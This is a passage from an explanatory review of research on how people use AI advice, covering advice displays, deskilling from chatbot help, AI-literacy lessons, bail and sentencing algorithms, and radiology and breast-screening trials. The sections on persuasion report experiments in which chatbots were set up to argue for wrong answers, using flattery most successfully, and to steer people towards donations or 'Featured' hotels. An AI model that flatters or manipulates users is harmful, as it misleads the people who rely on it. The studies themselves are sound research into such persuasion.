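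| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments and explanations added | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The richest display made people more accurate because it made them agree more with an AI that was usually right, but it did not help them spot the AI's errors. Participants would still have done better by copying the AI every time. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, that display would lower their accuracy once the AI was right less than about 47% of the time.

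Agreement between the two assessments influenced participants most. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, which meant agreement was no sign that its advice was right. Even so, when participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed right advice more often (80.0% against 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). Showing them that the assessments disagreed changed nothing. Both assessments came from the same AI model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

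The evidence on wrong advice is weaker than the evidence on right advice, because only four of each participant's 16 cars came with wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice less often when they saw the separate assessments (35.8% of the time, versus 41.9%), but the difference was barely statistically significant. Written explanations made people follow right advice more often and did not clearly change how they dealt with wrong advice. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved more on the performance of people working alone when the AI explained itself. Shi and colleagues' raters fit the same pattern, as they became worse at catching a model's mistakes when they saw its reasons.

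### Limiting the options

All of these designs leave the person to decide when to trust the adviser, which people do badly. The AI can instead remove the worst choices and let the person pick from the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people in a forest fire game. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning square of a map before it spreads.

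An AI gives each burning square a score from 0 to 1, and the player may choose any square whose score is within a set margin of the highest score. If three squares score 1.00, 0.95 and 0.60 and the margin is 0.1, the player chooses between the first two. A small random boost sometimes lets in another square. With a margin of 1 the player can choose any square, and with a margin of 0 the AI in effect makes every decision.

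The best margin was about 0.1. Players with that margin scored about 30% better than players with a free choice, and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. The gain over the AI is unusual because the AI was far better at the game than people, and in that situation people with AI advice normally don't beat the AI alone. Players only had to choose well among options that the AI rated almost equally, where a poor choice does little harm, and did not have to know when the AI was wrong.

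The gain over the AI is small, though, and may be partly luck, because the researchers tried dozens of margins and reported the best one, which tends to exaggerate the gain. They also describe the game as a toy. A fairer test would fix the margin in advance and use a new group of players.

A restricted menu can also leave out the right answer. If a doctor has felt a lump that isn't in the software's records, the form might offer a repeat mammogram but not a biopsy. The method suits decisions in which the AI has nearly all the relevant information, as it did in the game. For other decisions, the doctor needs a way to override the menu, and then must again judge when the AI is wrong.

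### Combining independent judgements

Shi and colleagues' approach of collecting people's answers before any advice appears also avoids relying on their trust. A formula can then average each answer with the AI's, which helps because errors partly cancel out. If two judges make errors with the same typical size (standard deviation) σ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With σ = 10, the average has a typical error of 7.1 if the errors are unrelated, 8.7 if the correlation is 0.5, and 10 if the judges always make the same mistakes.

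The experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues shows, almost by accident, how large the benefit can be. Their "AI" advice was the average of answers that an earlier group of people had given without help.

| Task | One person alone | Average of the earlier group |
|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% right | 90.1% right |
| City in a photograph | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 72.7% | 78.1% |
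| Income from census data | 70.1% | 78.1% |

Nobody had received training or computer advice. When new participants saw a slightly noisy version of these averages and could revise their answers, their final scores were between 74% and 77% on all four tasks. They used the formula's result less effectively than the formula had used people's judgements.

Equal weights work badly when one judge is much better than the other. If the AI's typical error is 10 and the doctor's is 30, and the errors are unrelated, the simple average has a typical error of 15.8, worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI 90% of the weight reduces the error to 9.5. So a weak judge can still help a little if the designer knows how weak it is, but that benefit shrinks as AI improves. Yes-or-no answers leave less to average, and in Shi and colleagues' tests, choosing between the two judges by their confidence did not beat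 the better judge alone.

The gain also depends on people staying independent, and constant advice makes them less so. In the experiment by Noti and Chen, people without advice predicted zero risk for a defendant 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were among their most accurate. The algorithm never predicted zero. People who saw its prediction after every estimate learned to almost never predict zero, even in the estimates they made before seeing it. People who received advice only on selected cases still predicted zero 11% of the time. Recording a doctor's opinion before showing the advice may therefore not be enough, and a hospital may need to keep some cases free of advice.

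### What short online tasks cannot show

Participants took about 12 minutes to finish the hiring experiment and about 17 to finish the used-car experiment, and got no feedback during the task on whether their decisions were right. They therefore could not learn that an adviser exaggerates, or that agreement between its two assessments means nothing. Noti and Chen's scarcity effect might also wear off over months of use. Such experiments measure a first reaction to an adviser, so they don't show how a doctor would respond after years of working with the same system.

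The participants were also mostly paid volunteers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers benefit less from AI than other people, so online results may understate what professionals would gain. Professionals may also bring knowledge that no online task supplies. In the hiring game, the researchers created this knowledge by telling participants the role and hiding it from the algorithm. Doctors don't know exactly which facts the software lacks, and some of what they think they know is wrong.

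In all of these tasks, the researchers could score every decision because they had invented the applicants or already knew how the cases had turned out. A hospital that wants to design advice around its doctors' mistakes has to find those mistakes first, and it may never learn whether treatment would have worked for an untreated patient. A doctor who overrides an AI adviser and turns out to be wrong may also have to explain the decision to the patient's family, a pressure absent from these tasks.

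None of these experiments took the adviser away at the end to see how people managed alone. Noti and Chen came closest, because their participants always made a first estimate without help. With practice, those estimates moved closer to the algorithm's, but they hardly became more accurate.

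## What people learn or lose when they work with AI

Other experiments study what people learn from working with AI. Some teach people how AI works and then have a chatbot try to persuade them. Some use a program to find a good way of making decisions and then teach it to people. Others let people practise with AI and then measure how well they do without it.

### Lessons about AI

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems can do, where they fail and when to trust them. From February 2025, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that supply or use AI systems to take steps to give their staff enough AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing that requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. Neither text includes a test of whether staff can recognise wrong advice.

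How often chatbots err depends a lot on the question, so a useful lesson has to do more than make people suspicious. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) prepared a chatbot for an experiment on fractions by sending it 55 invented messages from learners and adjusting its instructions until it behaved as intended. In the last three rounds, every number it gave was right. Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong about a third of the time on AI-safety questions that Shi and colleagues chose because models find them hard. Someone who was equally wary of chatbots on both topics would reject many right answers about fractions.

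Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. Learners go through the three stages that developers use. They first predict the next word of a text, then answer questions by imitating sample answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers, trying to pick the one that a scoring system rates higher. A score on the screen changes after every choice, and a short note explains a point such as why models invent facts. Some exercises deal with persuasion, including one in which learners produce a persuasive message about losing weight.

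The final sample was 274 adults in the United States. Half took this lesson, in which they played the model, and the others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Afterwards, the lesson group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70, against 51.4 in the video group, an effect size (d) of about 0.6. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, from about 5 to about 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

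Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one asked for money with no particular cause, and one helped book a hotel and marked certain hotels as "Featured". The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had taken the lesson. If half of an untaught group gave in, about 37% of a taught group would, with a plausible range from 25% to almost 50%.

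The trial did not test whether people notice wrong advice, which is a different skill from resisting persuasion. The chatbots' success rate fell in all three situations, including the one with a charity, where refusing isn't better judgement in the way that refusing a swindler is. There is slight evidence that the lesson made people more discerning. Among those who paid, participants who had the lesson gave more than the others to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But these figures cover only people who paid, and the lesson affected who paid. The chatbots also appeared within minutes of the lesson, so the trial did not measure whether the effect lasted a week.

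Other work suggests that knowledge of AI makes people more selective about trusting it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a study in which general digital skill increased trust in medical AI, while AI literacy reduced it. It also reports that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge trust it most accurately, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. This pattern comes from comparing people who already differ in experience, so it is weak evidence of how a course would affect trust.

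*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes courses in which students at first accepted AI output uncritically and grew frustrated when it failed them on something important. By the end, they accepted suggestions in areas where they had already checked the AI, and they verified or overrode its suggestions when more was at stake. These are teachers' observations without a comparison group. The paper calls for a randomized trial comparing this approach with a facts-only lesson and with no lesson, and measuring what people do with AI after a delay. The delay matters because the effects of similar lessons against misinformation weaken after about 13 days unless people get a refresher.

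### Finding out that the adviser was wrong

People might also learn when to distrust a chatbot just by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants could change their answer after each conversation.

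When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which chatbots to trust. A chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they followed the chatbot that was always wrong at least as often as the one that was always right. Participants tended to rely heavily on the chatbots from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

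Everyday use is less likely to teach people AI literacy when they don't find out whether the AI's advice was right. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe soon learns whether it worked, but doctors often don't learn how the advice they received turned out. Employers could train staff without a course by regularly showing them the results of past advice. The experiments lasted only five conversations, though, and a chatbot that errs on one question in 20 would give people far fewer chances to learn than one that is always wrong.

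Knowing the subject helped participants resist persuasion a little, and people who enjoy effortful thinking also resisted it better. The chatbots were no better at arguing for true answers than for false ones, except when participants had been very confident of their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with successful persuasion.

### Programs that discover a strategy and teach it

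AI can also teach people to make decisions without it. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and his colleagues have built programs that work out a good strategy for a decision and then explain it. They call this AI-powered boosting. Unlike a lesson on Bayes' rule, it doesn't require anyone to know the best strategy beforehand.

The program starts with a model of the decision in which looking at each piece of information has a cost. In one game, the player moves a spider along a web in three steps and collects the rewards on its path. The rewards are hidden, and looking at one costs $1. The first step is worth between −4 and 4, the second between −8 and 8, and the third between −48 and 48. The program searches for the strategy with the highest value of

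expected reward − cost of a look × expected number of looks

The best strategy is to look at the end points first and to move as soon as one of them shows 48. The end points of two paths can differ by 96, while their first steps can differ by at most 8. Many people look at the first steps first instead.

The program's strategy is a list of what to do in each situation, too long for anyone to memorise. A second program therefore takes examples of the strategy in use and finds a short logical rule that describes them. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, showed people such rules as flowcharts. The flowcharts improved decisions more than training that told people how well they had done and what the right choice would have been.

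Following a flowchart for each click was tedious, so Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, added a program that turns the rule into steps with a stopping point. A dictionary then replaces abstract terms with words such as "hotels" or "interest rates". The researchers wrote the dictionary themselves and chose the wording that worked best in pilot tests.

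Researchers tested the instructions on 109 people in two tasks that need foresight. In the first, participants planned a road trip that had to end in a city with an airport, and each hotel price they looked up cost them $10. Ordinary hotels cost between $30 and $45. Airport hotels cost between $260 and $380, except for one at $20. The instructions told people to check the most distant hotels first and to stop once they found the lowest possible price. In the second, they chose between three mortgages after looking at up to three interest rates. The rates for the last 25 years mattered most, and the instructions told them to look at those first.

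| | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cheapest mortgage | 80.7% | 46.8% |
| Spent on the road trip, including look-ups | $224 | $263 |

Participants could ignore the instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout. The researchers do not know whether people understood the strategy or merely complied, and they never removed the instructions to find out. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test for a boost requires removing the intervention, so nobody yet knows whether these instructions are one.

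### Does the strategy stay with the learner?

A related study did remove the help. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, built a tutor that tracks which rewards a player looks at in the spider game. After a poor click, the tutor highlights the better click and makes the player wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. Other participants practised with feedback only on their moves, or with no feedback. All participants then worked alone. In the table, a random path scores 0 and the best known strategy scores 100.

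| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, straight away | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Longer flight-planning game, straight away | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Longer flight-planning game, a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Road trip, straight away | 52 | 49 | 44 |

The skill lasted for a day and carried over to a harder game with a different story. On the road trip, which looked nothing like the training, tutoring's advantage over practice alone shrank to a d of 0.18, and its advantage over feedback on moves could have been due to chance. Tutored players checked an airport hotel first on 46% of trips, although nearly all of them had used the equivalent strategy in the spider game. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in real life, because participants did both tasks in one online session. People also kept using the strategy in a game where it had no particular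 advantage, so they had not learned when to use it.

In *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, Heindrich and Lieder (2024) used a task closer to a business decision, modelled on an Iranian financial institution that had to choose between five projects with the help of six advisers. Their program's strategy was to ask the most reliable adviser about the most important criterion, and to seek a second opinion only if that adviser gave the top mark. The program stopped searching if the second adviser agreed.

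In a test straight after ten practice rounds, people with the tutor beat those who had practised alone (d = 0.35) and those whose tutor gave random feedback (d = 0.31). On a scale where asking questions at random scores 0 and the program itself scores 1.17, the tutored group averaged 0.33, a little over a quarter of the program's score, and the other two groups averaged about 0. Most of the tutored group learned whom to ask, but they got the second opinion only 11% of the time, compared with 7% for people without a tutor.

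*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomized trial of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, in British classrooms. Among students who needed help with one topic, those helped by LearnLM were about 10 percentage points more likely to succeed on the next topic than those given fixed hints (interval 5 to 15 points). Their success rate was probably also higher than the 61% among students who had only human tutors.

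### Practising with a chatbot and working without it

Most people use chatbots to get a job done rather than to learn. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments on how this kind of help affects people once it is gone. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The table covers the three problems given without AI.

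| | Solved after AI help | Solved with no AI at any point | Skipped after AI help | Skipped with no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but someone using GPT-5 could meet that threshold without knowing any fractions. Exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group.

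The second experiment removed this flaw by testing everybody on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. The comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the other group lost the AI. Among the 585 people analyzed, the gap was 6 points (d = 0.20), and the difference in skipped problems could easily be due to chance. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The gap was 13 points among 168 people, so the effect is not confined to arithmetic, though its size is less certain.

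In the second experiment, later scores varied with how people said they had used the chatbot. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the later problems, the 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so these differences may only mean that better or more motivated solvers asked for hints. This selection can have a large effect, as the non-users beat the comparison group by 12 points although neither had any help. The early test found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy questions and was unlikely to detect one.

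A rough estimate avoids the comparison between types of user. If the AI harmed only the people who asked for answers, their loss must be large enough to produce the 6-point gap for the whole AI group:

6 ÷ 0.61 = about 10 points

That is a little less than the 12 points between the answer-seekers and the comparison group.

Much of this may be missed practice rather than loss. The comparison group had worked through 11 more problems by themselves and seen the solution whenever they went wrong, while someone who copied 11 answers had not practised. Liu and colleagues also think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. But people may also have been annoyed at losing a helper they valued, a reaction that could pass within minutes. The comparison group lost a sidebar too, but had less reason to mind.

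### Schools and logic puzzles

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025 from a field experiment on high-school mathematics. According to Maier and colleagues' summary, students who practised with a plain chatbot scored higher than students without AI during practice, but lower on the exam that followed, which they took without the chatbot. The chatbot users asked for a solution in most of their conversations, and they did not notice that they had learned less.

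Another group in the same experiment practised with a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Maier and colleagues report that this prevented the loss, while Liu and colleagues report that it only partly did. Either way, these students ended up no better at mathematics than those who had practised without AI.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could buy the position of one randomly chosen object from an AI that was always right, for 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle was worth one point.

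At the end, the groups with and without AI placed the same number of objects correctly, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle and those without AI took 92. The number of objects placed correctly per minute, which combines accuracy and speed, rose from the first phase to the last by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence that people gained less with cheap help than without AI was weak (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test).

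Wu and colleagues also estimated that people who spent more of the middle phase thinking before asking for help improved more. One extra minute of solo work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The number of requests made no difference after they controlled for solo work. This again compares people who chose how to work, but it fits the results of Liu and colleagues, since an object's position is closer to a hint than to an answer, and the harm was small.

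### Hints, delays and feedback on one's own reliance

These results suggest several ways to make a chatbot less harmful to learning, and researchers have tested some of them. A chatbot can give hints instead of answers, as in Bastani's experiment. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that making this compulsory can reduce weaker students' motivation and that users find ways around the restriction. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that delaying help or having users make a first attempt would protect solo thinking.

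In their own experiment, Maier and colleagues left the chatbot unrestricted and tried to change how people used it. The 704 participants, in Britain, practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without AI. They knew about the test from the start. The chatbot explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if the user asked for it.

One method gave learners feedback after each problem. A short message described how they had relied on the chatbot, explained what that meant for practice, and suggested something to watch in their own understanding. It did not tell them to ask for less help. The other method awarded 10 points for a correct answer without AI or with only general guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

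| Group | Share of practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and reward | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with feedback together solved about 5 percentage points more of the test problems than the two without. The evidence for this difference is modest, because the 95% interval just includes no effect. The result passed the researchers' threshold because they had planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for the effect they predicted. The feedback seemed to work by making people less likely to ask for one full answer after another. After asking for one, people asked for the next as well 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it. The groups with feedback still did no better on the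 test than people who had never had a chatbot, so the feedback may protect learning without adding to it.

The reward had no clear benefit. People who could earn it used the chatbot less, but most of their requests were still for complete answers. Paying people less for using any substantial help doesn't show them which help is worth having.

Access to the chatbot alone did little harm here, with 62% solved against 65%, a gap that chance could explain. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask explicitly for an answer put people off. Fewer than 40% of the chatbot-only group ever asked for one, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' AI users relied mainly on answers. People also knew that a test was coming, which gave them a reason to practise. The study's margin of error allows for a loss as large as the 6 points in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, so the two results are compatible.

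This kind of feedback combines the two remedies, because the designer changes the product so that using it trains the person. It may matter most for people who doubt their own ability. In this study, less confident participants asked for full answers more often and did worse on the test, though the feedback helped them no more than it helped others.

### When the tool is always at hand

Unaided performance may matter little if the AI is always available. Suppose an office worker uses AI for 99 of every 100 calculations, and copying its answers has lowered their unaided success rate from 77% to 71%, as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. In 10,000 calculations, they would do 100 alone and get 6 more wrong. An accurate AI could easily prevent at least that many errors in the other 9,900. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which handing a task to an outside aid improved memory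 for new material. A doctor who leaves the arithmetic to software may spend the time saved talking to the patient, and none of these experiments measured what people did with the effort they saved.

The balance of gains and losses from using AI is different for someone who is still learning. Liu and colleagues point out that fractions are a step towards algebra. A pupil who never masters them cannot follow later lessons, even with an AI that solves each problem correctly. Similarly, a medical student who has never worked out what a positive test means may be unable to learn to recognise when the software's starting assumptions do not fit a patient.

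The answer also changes when the person's job is to check the AI. Jones and colleagues' participants resisted false arguments better than true ones only when they were very sure of their own answers. Someone who can no longer solve the problem is unlikely to have that confidence or to have good reason for it.

These losses are hard for other people to see. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle study, forecasts based on people's earlier results overestimated the later solo performance of those who had used the AI and underestimated that of those who had not. A manager who judges staff by work they do with AI would likewise overestimate what they can do alone. The students in Bastani's study also misjudged their own learning.

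The value of being able to do a task unaided depends on the task. People lose little by forgetting how to do a calculation that software gets right and that they don't need in order to learn anything else. But skill in making a judgement is worth protecting if someone has to defend or check that judgement, or if later learning builds on it. Occasional tasks without AI, which Huang and Vishnoi suggest, are one way to protect it.

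### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues' experiments took about a quarter of an hour, and half of Wu and colleagues' participants finished within 56 minutes. The loss must level off with longer use, because at 6 points for each quarter of an hour, a person who starts by solving 77% of problems would solve none after a little over three hours of AI help. It may even shrink as people get used to working with and without the tool. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the difference would last until the next day.

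Huang and Vishnoi's model predicts that small differences in how much people delegate can also grow, because people who lose skill have more reason to delegate. A session lasting minutes can show at most the first step of that process. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui over a more relevant period, in which university students who had used AI for coursework had lasting losses. The best evidence on experienced workers comes from doctors after months of AI-assisted practice.

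The short experiments also mostly involved people practising a skill that was rusty or new. An adult brushing up on fractions in an online study differs from a radiologist with 20 years of experience, whose skill may fade more slowly or may need regular use. The positive findings are limited too. The tutor that taught players to look at end points first still had an effect a day later, but nobody checked after a month.

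A year-long trial would need a comparison group that avoids chatbots. Liu and colleagues could only ask theirs to avoid them for about 15 minutes.

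## AI advice in hospitals and courts

Some courts and hospitals have used AI advisers for years, and their records show how judges and doctors treat advice that affects real defendants and patients. Researchers have also tested AI advisers with professionals under realistic conditions. Bail decisions are a useful place to start because the law gives the judge one narrow goal, so it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake.

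### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and past arrests, then recommended release or detention. The judge's report also contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless.

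Judges overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse with their overrides than the algorithm would have done alone, and that 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random.

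### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

These estimates require knowing what detained defendants would have done if released, because the algorithm would have released some of them. No court has that information, since court records show only what released defendants did. Released defendants with the same score are a poor substitute, because the judge may have seen something reassuring in their reports.

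Angelova and colleagues first compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A strict judge has less misconduct simply because fewer defendants are free to commit it. They therefore compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − estimated misconduct rate among defendants the algorithm would have released

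The researchers estimate the misconduct rate if every low-score defendant went free by comparing judges who work rotating shifts. A defendant's time of arrest determines which judge they get, so judges on similar shifts see similar defendants, but some judges release more of them. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of low-score defendants see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see a rate of 13%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14%. Repeating the calculation for different score limits gives the algorithm's results at every release rate.

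In the real data, the estimated rate if everybody were released was 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the defendants judges released. So judges seem to have detained people who were, on average, no riskier than those they released.

The 90% figure has a standard error of about 6 points and changes little under other assumptions. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any possible behaviour by the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Weighting offences by their cost to society gave 91%. The comparison with random choice is much less certain, plausibly anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

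The judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything beyond the information the algorithm used. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who questions the defendant might have better reasons to overrule the advice.

### What the better judges did differently

Better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court cannot identify its best judges by counting how often they overrule the algorithm. Experience, gender and political affiliation did not predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

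Better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges used these facts to beat the algorithm, so this is one of the few cases of complementarity outside the laboratory.

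Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts matter, such as a defendant's finances when setting cash bail, but they did not test such a course. All the judges had already been trained in how the risk scores worked. The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether this training helped, but the judges still made bad overrides.

Public pressure did not improve the decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

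Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, judges, unlike volunteers in online experiments, may worry about being blamed if someone they release commits a crime, and may expect less blame if the algorithm recommended release.

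### Risk scores in sentencing

Sentencing judges may pursue several goals at once, which makes their overrides harder to assess. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened when judges in Virginia began to receive scores for a convicted person's risk of reoffending. Sentences became longer for defendants with high scores and shorter for those with low scores, but the researchers found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

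Part of the reason was that judges consistently departed from the advice by being lenient with young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend and so have high risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Someone who measures only reoffending would count this leniency as an error, although the judges may have been applying a principle that the algorithm leaves out. Training judges to follow the scores more closely would have meant harsher sentences for young people. A designer who wanted to fit the advice to the judges would have to decide whether their leniency is a bias to correct or a goal to include.

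### Radiologists with a more accurate adviser

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested AI advice on 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the patient had a given condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to patients' histories. The researchers compared every answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

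The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing patients' clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. In laboratory studies, people usually do better with AI help than alone, so the radiologists gained less from it than volunteers typically do.

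The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how radiologists combine the two sources:

log-odds with AI = d × log-odds alone + b × evidence from the AI

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Someone who combined the information correctly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1), and would count as the AI's evidence only what it added to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

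Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20% while the AI puts it at 40%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves up to 32%. But if both were reacting to the same faint shadow, the AI's estimate adds almost no information and the radiologist should have stayed near 20%. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight and ignored the overlap would go up to 60%. Teaching radiologists only to trust the AI more could therefore make this mistake worse. They would also need to learn to consider what the AI could have noticed that they had not.

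Before using the AI, radiologists in the experiment learned how developers had built and tested it and that it used only the X-ray. They also saw 50 example patients with its predictions and had to pass a comprehension test. Everyone received this training, so its effect is unknown, but it was not enough to produce a gain on average. About 48% of the radiologists did improve with AI, though experience and unaided accuracy did not predict which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis by Daniel Martin, who found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Feedback on their own accuracy might therefore help radiologists more than additional information about the AI.

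Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how a hospital should divide cases, given how radiologists behave. For one common finding, the best plan gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Radiologists also took slightly longer with AI help than without it. If they combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment correctly, the best plan would give them many more cases with AI help. The best division therefore depends on whether training can correct how radiologists use the AI.

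The radiologists were reading old cases, so no patient depended on their answers. But they were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally read the X-rays, and cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The AI dates from 2019, and a newer one would probably be more accurate, which would strengthen the case for letting it decide alone when it is confident.

### Breast screening in Sweden

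The evidence on AI in hospitals is more favourable for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported method, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk, then one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

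| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

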